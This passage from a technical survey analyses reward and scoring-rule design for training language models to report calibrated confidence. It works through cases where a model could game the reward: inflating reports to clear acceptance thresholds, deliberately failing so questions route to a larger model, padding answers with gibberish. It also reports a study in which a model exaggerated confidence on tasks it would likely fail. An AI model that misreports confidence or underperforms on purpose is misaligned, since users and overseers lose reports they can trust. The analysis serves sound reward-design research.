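Results also depend on chance. In some early runs on HotpotQA-Modified with the correctness-only, Brier and Overconfidence-1 rewards, the average reported probability settled near 10 percent and stayed there for hundreds of steps. The model often described itself as highly confident but wrote "10", apparently using a 0-to-10 scale. When Tan and colleagues repeated these runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly went away. Differences of a few points between single runs are therefore weak evidence that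 one reward is better than another.

A reward's place on the spectrum also affects accuracy. Rewards nearer the underconfident end give less for honest answers to hard questions (see the last column of the first table). On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 was about 14 points less accurate with the hybrid than with the Brier reward, even though the hybrid satisfies the condition for effort everywhere. Tan and colleagues plausibly suggest that heavy penalties on high reports push an overconfident model towards responses with low reports, which are right less often, so it has fewer right answers to learn from. Accuracy varied much less between these rewards on the other datasets.

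### Several answers, each with a probability

A doctor with incomplete information may want three possible diagnoses and a probability for each. The 1966 exam design of Shuford and colleagues already allowed this. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train language models for it. The model writes K different answers in a single response, with a report q_i for each, and the reward is

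R = Σ c_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − c_i)²,

where c_i is 1 if answer i is right.

Each report appears in only one squared term, so the best report for every answer is its own chance p_i. An honest answer adds (1 − 1/K)p_i + p_i²/K to the expected reward. This amount rises with p_i, so when only one answer can be right, the model does best to list the K most likely answers. Because the formula averages the Brier penalties but adds up the correctness rewards, each answer has λ = 1 and k = 1/K. With K = 3, an honest answer with a 10 percent chance adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 when K = 1. The incentive to report accurately is weaker, though, because a report that is off by 0.2 loses 0.013 instead of 0.04.

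Small changes to what the reward counts can break the incentive for honesty or for effort. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability reported for the right answer, or 0 if the right answer isn't listed, and the reports must sum to at most 1. If the model lists three answers with chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, its best reports are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. It does best by reporting as if its list were complete, because it isn't penalized when the right answer is missing. Scoring the report for every listed answer, right or wrong, prevents this.

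The correctness reward must also cover every scored answer. If it covered only the first, the model could fill the other places with gibberish, report a probability of 0 for each, and get perfect Brier scores there. A single bonus for having at least one right answer works when only one can be right, but not always when several can. Suppose K = 3 and the first answer has a 0.9 chance of being right. A second, independent answer with a 0.4 chance raises the chance of the bonus by 0.04, but its Brier penalty under honest reporting is 0.08, so gibberish earns more. The design must also prevent repeats, since listing the best answer three times would triple its reward. Puri and colleagues use a format reward to enforce distinct answers.

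They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA questions with at least one needed paragraph missing, and short programming tasks (MBPP). The comparison model was trained with the usual Brier reward to give one answer with a probability, and they sampled it three times. Repeated answers evidently count only once in the number of right answers.

| Dataset | Right answers per set, one answer sampled three times | Right answers per set, three answers together | Single chosen answer right, one-answer model | First answer right, three-answer model |
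|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| MBPP | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

The three-answer model found more right answers on every dataset and used less than half as many tokens. On DDXPlus, though, the accuracy of its first answer was 12 points lower. The reward counts all three places equally, so training doesn't favor the first answer.

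Separate probabilities also don't show how the answers relate. If two diagnoses each have a 0.5 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 if they exclude each other, but only 0.5 if they always occur together. For datasets with several right answers, Puri and colleagues compute this chance as 1 − Π(1 − q_i), which assumes independence and gives 0.75 here. A developer who needs this probability would have to ask for it and score it separately.

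Scoring only a combined probability causes the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues asked their model for a probability on each step of a solution but could check only the final answer, so they multiplied the step probabilities and scored the product. If the model puts 0.8 on every step of a wrong ten-step solution, the product is 0.11, which is a reasonable probability for the whole solution even if most of the steps are wrong. Scoring the minimum instead pushes the model to put a low probability on the weakest step, but it can still give the other steps any higher probability. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, calibration error fell from 0.46 before training to 0.31 with the product and 0.26 with the minimum.

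## When someone acts on the report

So far, the report has affected only its own score. In practice, people and programs act on reports. A user accepts or rejects an answer, a program passes doubtful cases to a larger model, or a manager picks a project. If the total reward depends on that decision, a false report can earn more than an honest one even when the score is strictly proper.

### A benefit for clearing a threshold

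Suppose a user accepts an answer when its report q is at least t, and acceptance adds a fixed benefit B to the model's reward. With the answer fixed and k times the Brier score, the expected reward is

−kp(1 − p) − k(q − p)² + B if q ≥ t,

and the same without B if q < t. A model with p of at least t gets the benefit by being honest. A model with a lower p can get it by reporting exactly t, which costs k(t − p)². This is worthwhile whenever

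t − p < √(B/k).

With B = 0.04, k = 1 and t = 0.8, the best report is 0.8 for every p between 0.6 and 0.8. The user wants answers with at least an 80 percent chance of being right but ends up accepting some with just over a 60 percent chance. A fixed bonus for high reports has the same effect, but a developer can find it in the reward code more easily than a benefit that comes through someone's decision.

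| Weight k | √(B/k) for B = 0.04 | Values of p that lead to a report of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.78 to 0.80 |

Halving the gap requires four times the weight. No finite weight eliminates the gap, because the penalty for rounding up shrinks to zero as p approaches t while the benefit stays at B.

The weight condition also limits k. Under the Brier score, best effort requires k ≤ λ. If acceptance is worth a tenth as much as a right answer, then B = 0.1λ and the gap is at least √0.1, or about 0.32, however the developer scales the rewards.

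A user who knows B/k can still make the right decisions by raising the threshold from t to t + √(B/k). With k = 4, the user accepts only reports of 0.9 or more. Models with p between 0.8 and 0.9 will then report 0.9, and models with p below 0.8 will report honestly, so the user accepts exactly the answers with p of at least 0.8. This works only if t + √(B/k) is at most 1 and the model has learned to give the report that maximizes its reward.

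### Offsetting the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied experts who care what the decision maker does. In his example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast before choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, a payment that accounts for the expert's stake, and proves that honesty is optimal exactly when the payment equals a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. In the threshold example, the developer subtracts B whenever the user accepts, which leaves only the score.

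The expert doesn't need to know the decision policy in advance, as long as the principal promises to make the deduction. But the result assumes that the principal knows the expert's benefit exactly, that the decision doesn't change the outcome, and that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision is. A human expert may also refuse to take part unless the payment is high enough, a problem that doesn't arise in training.

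Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score with weight k, the best report is then within √(2δ/k) of p. If the true benefit is 0.05 and the developer subtracts 0.04, the remaining 0.01 can still move the best report by up to 0.1 at k = 1. If the developer subtracts too much, models with p just above t report just below it.

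Boutilier also suggests making the score steeper only near decision boundaries. Suppose a benefit of 0.01 remains at t = 0.8. Raising the curvature w from 2 to 50 for reports between 0.7 and 0.8 shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.02. The weight condition then requires λ to be at least 2.2. Raising k everywhere to get the same gap would require k = 25, and therefore λ of at least 25.

Keeping the threshold secret also reduces misreporting. Suppose B = 0.04, k = 4, and the model is told only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It then overstates p by at most 0.025, compared with at most 0.1 when it is told the exact threshold. Boutilier notes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport without eliminating it.

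If the developer controls the benefit, a better solution is to make it depend on the outcome, as in the quiz that lets people decline to answer. For a threshold of 0.8, an accepted answer earns b if right and loses 4b if wrong. The same decision is then best for both the model and the user at every p, so the honest report gets both the best score and the best decision.

### When nobody checks rejected answers

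A deployed system may learn whether an answer was right only if someone used it. Suppose users accept an answer only when its reported probability q is at least t. Accepted answers earn the combined reward c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and rejected answers earn 0. If an answer has chance p of being right, reporting t earns 2tp − t² on average, which is positive whenever p is above t/2. At t = 0.8, the best report is therefore 0.8 for every p between 0.4 and 0.8.

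Paying t², here 0.64, for every rejected answer corrects the decision, just as it does for "I don't know" answers. But all reports below t then earn the same amount, so the reward gives the model no incentive to make them accurate.

Random checks can make those reports accurate too. The developer checks a random 10 percent of the rejected answers and multiplies their rewards by 10, while the unchecked ones earn 0. Average rewards are then the same as if someone checked every answer, so the honest report is optimal at every p. Training is noisier, though, because a few answers carry very large rewards. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also uses audits to construct scores that discourage experts from manipulating events through their forecasts.

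A training program with an answer key doesn't have this problem, because it can check every answer, even those no one would accept. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) similarly proposes scoring recommendations against an external outcome, whether or not the principal follows them.

### Choosing among several actions

The problem is harder when an expert forecasts the result of each possible action and the principal takes the action that looks best. Only that action's result becomes known, so the expert can affect which forecast gets scored.

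*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. A market of experts puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If this expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns 0 for leaving the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns 2/9 on average under the Brier score summed over both outcomes, and the company has made the worse investment.

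Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. They asked only that the expert reveal the best action and give an honest forecast for it, which is weaker than requiring honest forecasts for every action. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike has this property when the principal always takes the action with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty by having the principal choose at random, with every action having some chance of being chosen, and divide the score by the chance of the action taken. If the company chooses solar 5 percent of the time, it multiplies the score for solar by 20. The expert then earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, however likely the company is to choose solar, and so gains nothing by lying about wind. Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honesty strictly optimal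 only if every action has a positive chance of being chosen. With a single expert there are exceptions, but only for rare forecasts.

The principal can make the chance of a bad action as small as they like, but the payments grow as that chance shrinks. The principal must also be willing to take an action that everyone expects to go badly.

The principal can avoid randomizing by asking one expert to recommend an action. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable score exists exactly when a convex function can represent the principal's preferences over outcome probabilities. This includes any principal who maximizes expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the principal always follows the recommendation, and the payment never favours a worse one, the payment can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended action's expected utility. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would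 favour actions with predictable outcomes, as the Brier score does when answers can earn partial credit.

For an answer that is simply right or wrong, expected utility is p, so this limit does no harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every suitable payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Under the equal-weight Brier reward, 2qc − q², a model that reports q buys 2q shares, each worth 1 if the answer is right, for a total of q². The next share is priced at q, so the model should keep buying until q reaches p.

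With two or more forecasters, the principal can use competition between them instead of randomizing. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one forecaster's gain is another's loss, and the principal takes the action that received the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. Under these rules, the principal chooses the best action in every equilibrium.

### Reports that change their own outcome

A forecast can also change the event it is about. McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that this doesn't happen, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption and lets the true chance of the event be a function f(q) of the report q. An honest report is then a fixed point, where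 q = f(q).

Strict properness isn't enough to make fixed points optimal. For any strictly proper score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some function f has that point as its only fixed point but gives another report a higher score. This is true even if f always changes by less than the report does. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless that report lies at the edge of the range.

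For a composite reward, one can calculate the size of the error. Raising q slightly changes the expected score in the usual way, and it also makes success more likely at the rate f′(q). At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects cancel:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × [λ + k(S(q,1) − S(q,0))] / (k w(q)).

The weight condition keeps the expression in square brackets from being negative, so a reward that encourages effort also encourages overstatement whenever a higher report makes success more likely.

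Suppose a model forecasts whether a project will succeed, and a higher forecast attracts more help. If the model reports q, the project succeeds with probability f(q) = 0.7 + α(q − 0.7). The honest report is 0.7, because f(0.7) = 0.7.

| Influence α | Best report, Brier alone | True chance after it | Best report, correctness + Brier | True chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
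| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Under the Brier score alone, the error can't exceed α/2. Adding the correctness reward, which is harmless when the outcome doesn't depend on the report, more than doubles the error in the first two rows.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and a known bound on f′, a different score can make the error arbitrarily small. One such score has G′(q) = e^(Kq), which keeps the error below that bound divided by K. If f′ is at most 0.3 and the error must stay below 0.01, K has to be 30. The curvature is then about 150 times as large at q = 2/3 as at q = 1/2, so a model would have far more reason to be accurate at 2/3 than at 1/2. They prove that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f whose slope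 stays within a given bound.

When a report affects the outcome, a forecaster may have several honest reports to choose from. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether customers withdraw their money, and run probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate if forecast. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of −0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 0.1, the forecast that makes a run unlikely.

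The training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who repeatedly adjusts its report to the latest outcome probabilities, while treating them as constant, reaches a fixed point under suitable conditions. A policy-gradient method doesn't treat them as constant, so if the report changes the outcome before the reward arrives, the update also reinforces reports that made the outcome easier to predict or more successful. Training on questions whose answers are already settled avoids this problem because f′ is then 0.

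### Training for acceptance and routing

Language models do respond to having a stake in whether their reports are accepted. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that receives a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. There is no scoring rule, so only the agent's reputation discourages false reports. In the paper's two-period game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, because users who expected honesty would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation.

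They then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. Arghal and colleagues calculate that this exaggeration eliminates 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because the reports no longer separate good cases from bad ones. The experiment prompted the model without training it, so it shows how the model already responds to incentives.

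Some training methods do include acceptance. *LACIE* (2024) builds its training data with a simulated listener that accepts or rejects each answer based on how confident it sounds. It treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, so the benefit of acceptance depends on whether the answer is correct. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each report according to which answers it would lead a user to accept at several levels of risk tolerance, and it substantially increases the share of questions answered at low risk. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses supervised training on worked reasoning to teach models when to act or escalate under stated costs.

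In the clearest routing experiment, the reward does not depend on the routing decision. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with rewards for correctness, format and confidence. The confidence reward penalizes the distance between the report and the share of correct answers in eight attempts at the question. After training, a question goes to a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, if the report is below that model's average accuracy. The table shows results on 500 problems similar to the training set, with a threshold of 0.69.

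| System | Accuracy | Share sent to the large model | Cost compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 69.0% | 100% | – |
| Small model trained on correctness only | 57.6% | 1% | −82% |
| Small model trained with the Brier score | 66.3% | 73% | +3% |
| Small model trained with their confidence reward | 67.5% | 60% | −7% |

The model rewarded only for correctness was so overconfident that it almost never handed off a question. Better reports made routing useful, but the savings on these hard problems were small. On other mathematics datasets, Zhang and colleagues cut the cost by 21.5 percent and lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

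Rewarding the small model for the whole system's final answer, combined with a Brier score on the small model's own answer, would encourage deliberate failure. Suppose the large model is right 69 percent of the time on every question and λ = k = 1. If the small model writes gibberish and reports 0, it gets a perfect Brier score and the question goes to the large model, so the total reward averages 0.69. An honest attempt that the system accepts earns p² on average, which is higher only when p is above 0.83. The small model would earn more by failing on purpose even on questions where it had an 80 percent chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the small model for its own answer, regardless of which model's answer the system would use.

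## Clipping, flooring and other nonlinear changes to the reward

Training code often keeps rewards within bounds because one extreme value can dominate an update. With the log score, some bound is necessary because the penalties are unlimited. Programmers use the word "clipping" for at least four operations, which have very different effects on honesty. The table shows the best report for a fixed answer under each operation.

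| Operation | Best report at p = 0.02 | Best report at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the report to between 0.01 and 0.99, then apply the log score | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Apply the log score, but raise any probability inside the logarithm to at least 0.01 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Add correctness and the Brier score (λ = k = 1), then raise negative totals to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Apply the log score and clip the probability ratio in PPO | 0.02 | 0.7 |

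### Limits on the report

The safest operation is to clip the report before scoring it. The program replaces any q below ε with ε and any q above 1 − ε with 1 − ε, then scores the clipped value whether the answer is right or wrong. If p lies between the limits, the honest report is still the only best one. If p is below ε, all reports from 0 to ε earn the same reward and tie for best, so the honest report is still among the best. The rule stays proper, and the only loss is that reports no longer reliably distinguish between probabilities beyond the same limit.

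Limiting the report also makes the log score's largest penalty finite, so a finite weight on correctness can now satisfy the weight condition:

λ/k ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The table sets λ = 1 and uses the largest k that this condition allows.

| Limit ε | Lowest log score | Smallest sufficient λ/k | Loss from reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.20 | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 2.94 | 0.052 |
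| 0.01 | −4.61 | 4.60 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 6.91 | 0.022 |

Tighter limits allow a heavier weight on the score, which strengthens the incentive for honesty between the limits. At its largest safe weight, the Brier score gives a loss of 0.040 for the same misreport. The log score gives a larger loss once ε is above about 0.02. But the model can then no longer gain by distinguishing a 99 percent chance from a 99.9 percent one.

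The smaller weight that Tan and colleagues used with the log score, k = 1/ln 202, matches a limit of exactly ε = 1/203, just below their lowest possible report of 1/202. They point out that the 1966 exam paper by Shuford and colleagues contained a "truncated logarithmic scoring system".

### Coarse scales and *Rewarding Doubt*

Many prompts ask for a whole number, so the model can choose only from a grid of reports. Tan and colleagues prove that under any smooth, strictly proper score, the best report is either the nearest grid value below p or the nearest one above it. If p lies beyond the end of the grid, the best report is the end value.

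The expected Brier score is always better for whichever of the two values is nearer to p, but the expected log score may not be. Suppose the neighbouring values are 0.01 and 0.1 and p = 0.05. Although 0.01 is nearer, 0.1 has the higher expected log score, because 0.01 brings a much larger penalty when the answer is right. The value with the higher expected log score changes from 0.01 to 0.1 at about p = 0.04, below the midpoint of 0.055.

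*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a log score with models that stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The program divided this number by 10 and limited the result to between 0.001 and 0.999. The paper's text describes both limits, but its printed formula applies only the lower one, so a wrong answer with confidence 10 would receive an infinite penalty. With both limits, 10 is the best report only when p exceeds about 0.978. At p = 0.97, the best report is 9, even though 10 is nearer.

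They then rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1. Tan and colleagues prove that rescaling a whole reward this way changes neither incentive. A response in the wrong format received −3. The model can always earn about 0.80 by stating a confidence of 5, so it has no reason to leave the confidence out.

The reward used by Bani-Harouni and colleagues contained no term for correctness, so applying it to the whole response would have encouraged the model to answer wrongly on purpose. They avoided this by having the model write its answer first, treating that answer as a fixed input, and training only the confidence that followed. The table shows results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, before and after training with PPO.

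| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 65.0% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.4% | 52.8% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

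Accuracy changed by less than two points in every case. It could have changed more, since the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, but nothing in the reward favored lower accuracy.

The gains carried over only partly to other questions. The Llama 3 model's calibration error on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29, although the reports separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did slightly better on TriviaQA, with an error of 0.019 against 0.023, but worse on the other two datasets.

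### A floor inside the logarithm

A common way to avoid taking the logarithm of 0 is to replace ln x with ln max(x, ε). At low reports, this changes the reward for a right answer but not for a wrong one, whereas a limit on the report would change both. With ε = 0.01, a right answer earns ln 0.01 = −4.61 at any report from 0 to 0.01, while a wrong answer earns −0.01 at a report of 0.01 and 0 at a report of 0. Lowering the report from 0.01 to 0 therefore leaves the reward unchanged if the answer is right and raises it slightly if the answer is wrong.

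The gain makes misreporting worthwhile even for some probabilities well above ε. A report of 0 earns p ln ε on average, while an honest report earns p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.02 these are −0.092 and −0.098, so reporting 0 is better. The two are equal at about p = 0.027. A forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 0 for any probability below that and, by symmetry, 1 for any probability above 0.973.

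For a small floor ε, the boundary is about eε, or 2.7ε. A floor of 0.001 affects only chances below 0.0027 or above 0.9973, while a floor of 0.1 makes 0 the best report for any chance below 0.24. The error hardly matters for a yes-or-no outcome when the floor is tiny. Limiting the report instead of the logarithm's argument removes the error and takes no more code.

The same floor can do more harm when a forecast covers many outcomes. Ye and colleagues use a floor of 0.001 in the log-score version of their forecasting reward and prove by counterexample that this version isn't proper. If one of two outcomes has a probability below 0.001, a forecaster gets a higher expected reward by reporting 0 for that outcome and 1 for the other than by reporting the true probabilities.

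A floor can also distort reports when every outcome's chance is above it, because small chances add up. Suppose one outcome has a 90 percent chance and 50 others have 0.2 percent each. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.716, while giving the most likely outcome a probability of 1 has an expected score of −0.691, so the floor makes complete certainty the best report. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor because it is already bounded.

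A developer might put a floor under the Brier score to soften its harshest penalties, but this distorts reports far more than a small floor in the logarithm does. Suppose no score may fall below −0.5. A report of 1 then scores −0.5 when the answer is wrong, so it averages −0.5(1 − p). An honest report averages −p(1 − p), which is worse for every p above one half. The best report is therefore 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below, just as with absolute error.

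### A floor or a cap on the total

Some developers want every reward to lie between 0 and 1, as the correctness reward does. With λ = k = 1 and the Brier score, a right answer earns 2q − q², which is already in that range, but a wrong answer earns −q², which is negative for any q above 0. Raising negative totals to 0 removes the whole penalty for wrong answers. The expected reward becomes p(2q − q²), which is highest at q = 1 for every p above 0, so the model earns the most by claiming certainty about any answer that has a chance of being right.

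Lowering the floor only partly fixes this. If totals can't fall below −b, for some b between 0 and 1, a report of 1 earns p − b(1 − p) on average, while an honest report earns p². The difference is (1 − p)(p − b), so reporting 1 earns more whenever p exceeds b. With a floor of −0.25, the best report is 1 for any answer with more than a 25 percent chance of being correct.

A cap has the opposite effect and discourages high reports. Suppose the total reward can't exceed 0.75. A right answer reaches the cap at a report of 0.5, and raising the report further only increases the penalty for being wrong. The best report is p up to 0.5, and exactly 0.5 for every larger p. Reports therefore no longer distinguish between probabilities above 0.5, but the cap creates no incentive to exaggerate.

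Totals under this reward run from −1 to 1, so the program can add 1 and divide by 2 to get rewards between 0 and 1 without either problem.

### PPO's clipped probability ratio

PPO's clipping changes the update, not the reward. It matters because PPO may take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. With a threshold of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping has no effect on the first step on each batch because every ratio is 1.

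This makes the estimated gradient biased, so theory alone can't rule out an effect on the reports. Bereket and Leskovec looked for one in a simulation. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", and trained a minimal model to report a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 under the log score. They compared one update per batch, where clipping can't take effect, with ten updates per batch at a normal clipping threshold and at an extremely strict one. The table gives the expected calibration error.

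| Algorithm | One update | Ten updates, threshold 0.2 | Ten updates, threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The errors are tiny throughout, and making the threshold 200 times stricter didn't change them. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, with eight updates per batch. The same three algorithms ended with errors of 0.036 to 0.040. The simulation is the better test, because every run of the gene experiment used clipping. The model couldn't influence the outcomes in either experiment, so they don't test whether clipping changes how a model chooses its answers.

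### Curved functions of the total

A floor and a cap each apply an increasing function u to the total reward R. A developer may also take a square root to shrink large rewards, or use a smooth curve to squeeze rewards into a fixed range. These functions keep the rewards in the same order, but the model maximizes an average, and the report that gives the highest average of R generally does not give the highest average of u(R).

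Let R₁ and R₀ be the totals for a right and a wrong answer at the report q, and let R be a smooth composite reward built from a strictly proper score. The slope formulas for proper scores then give a condition for the best report, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(R₁)/u′(R₀)].

The odds in the best report equal the true odds multiplied by the slope of u at the reward for a right answer and divided by its slope at the reward for a wrong answer. If u is a straight line, the two slopes are equal and the honest report is best. If u flattens out as rewards grow, and a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one, an extra unit of reward adds less to u after a right answer, so the best report is below p.

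Economists use the same mathematics to describe attitudes to risk. A person who gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar is risk-averse and will accept less money on average to avoid a bad outcome. Someone who gets more satisfaction from each extra dollar seeks risk. The floor at 0 encourages risk-seeking because it removes the downside of a gamble, and this leads to reports of certainty.

If the reward is the square root of 1 + c − (q − c)², where the 1 keeps the quantity under the root from going negative, the best report at p = 0.5 is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Before the square root, an honest report of 0.5 gives 1.75 for a right answer and 0.75 for a wrong one, while a report of 0.41 gives about 1.66 and 0.83. The lower report therefore loses about 0.09 when the answer is right and gains about 0.08 when it is wrong, which slightly reduces the average. After the square root, the lower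 report has the higher average, because the square root gives more weight to changes in the smaller reward.

The next table compares this with a square root of the score alone and with a square of the total.

| True chance p | Square root of 1 + Brier | Square root of 1 + c + Brier | Square of 1 + c + Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 |
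| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 |

With the score alone, the square root pulls reports toward one half, where the reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. When the correctness reward is added, a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one at every report above 0, so the square root pulls every report down. Squaring pushes reports up instead, and makes certainty the best report for any p of one half or more.

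Increasing λ makes this hedging worse. With 5c in place of c under the square root, the best report at p = 0.5 falls from 0.41 to 0.29. Changing k doesn't help, since the best report there stays at 0.41 whether k is 1 or 0.1.

The incentive for effort is more robust than the incentive for truthful reports. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every report, applying an increasing function to the reward can't reverse that order. The model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, but it then misreports the probability that the answer is right.

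A curved function can turn one scoring rule into another. Taking the exponential of the log score gives q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, which is the linear rule and pushes reports to 0 or 1. Taking the logarithm of the linear rule gives back the log score. A developer who converts log scores into probabilities to make them easier to read, and then trains on the result, removes the incentive to report honestly.

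### Hedging by people

In policy-gradient training, any risk aversion or risk seeking comes from how the code computes the reward. People have their own attitudes to risk, so researchers who paid them for probability reports met these problems long before language models. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy that, under the Brier score and for particular utility functions, risk-averse forecasters report something close to a uniform distribution and risk-seeking ones report very sharp distributions. The first and third columns of best reports above show similar behaviour.

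Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, added outside stakes, meaning anything else the expert could gain or lose from the event. They studied scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. When the expert's utility is linear in money, all three elicit the true probability. When the utility is curved and there is no outside stake, a scoring rule elicits the true probability only in the limit as its payments shrink to zero. If the expert also has an outside stake, all three methods can fail.

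The square-root examples fit this pattern. With the score alone and p = 0.7, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 moves the best report from 0.65 to almost 0.70. If the developer also adds a reward for correctness, shrinking the score term doesn't restore honesty, because the correctness reward is an outside stake.

Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium, and the odds formula suggests why. Suppose a risk-averse expert can buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. The expert trades until their true odds, multiplied by the ratio of slopes, equal the odds implied by the ticket price. If a scoring rule then adds a small payment, the expert reports that same product as their odds. The report therefore matches the market price, which everyone already knows, whatever the expert believes.

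Economists face this problem when they pay people both for decisions in a game and for accurate beliefs about it. A player who earns money if a partner cooperates can hedge by understating the chance of cooperation, which earns a larger accuracy payment if the partner doesn't cooperate. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people do this by comparing the usual payments with a design that in theory leaves no opportunity to hedge. Hedging wasn't a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was prominent and the incentive was strong, many subjects hedged, and some others changed their own play because they expected their partners to hedge.

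Armantier and Treich (2013) studied how risk-averse people's reports respond to larger scoring payments, a financial stake in the event, and a chance to hedge through a separate action. Their theory predicted distorted reports, and their experiment found them. Together, the two studies suggest that the distortion is real but that its size depends on whether people notice the opportunity to hedge. Training can produce hedging without any such awareness, because the update reinforces any sampled reports that happen to hedge and earn more.

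### Random payment and lotteries

One remedy is to pay for one randomly chosen task instead of paying the sum over all tasks. A player who will receive either the game payment or the accuracy payment, but never both, can't use one to insure against a low payment from the other. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) show that paying for one random task is essentially the only method that makes honest choices optimal in every task, assuming only that people prefer a set of choices that gives them something better whichever task is drawn.

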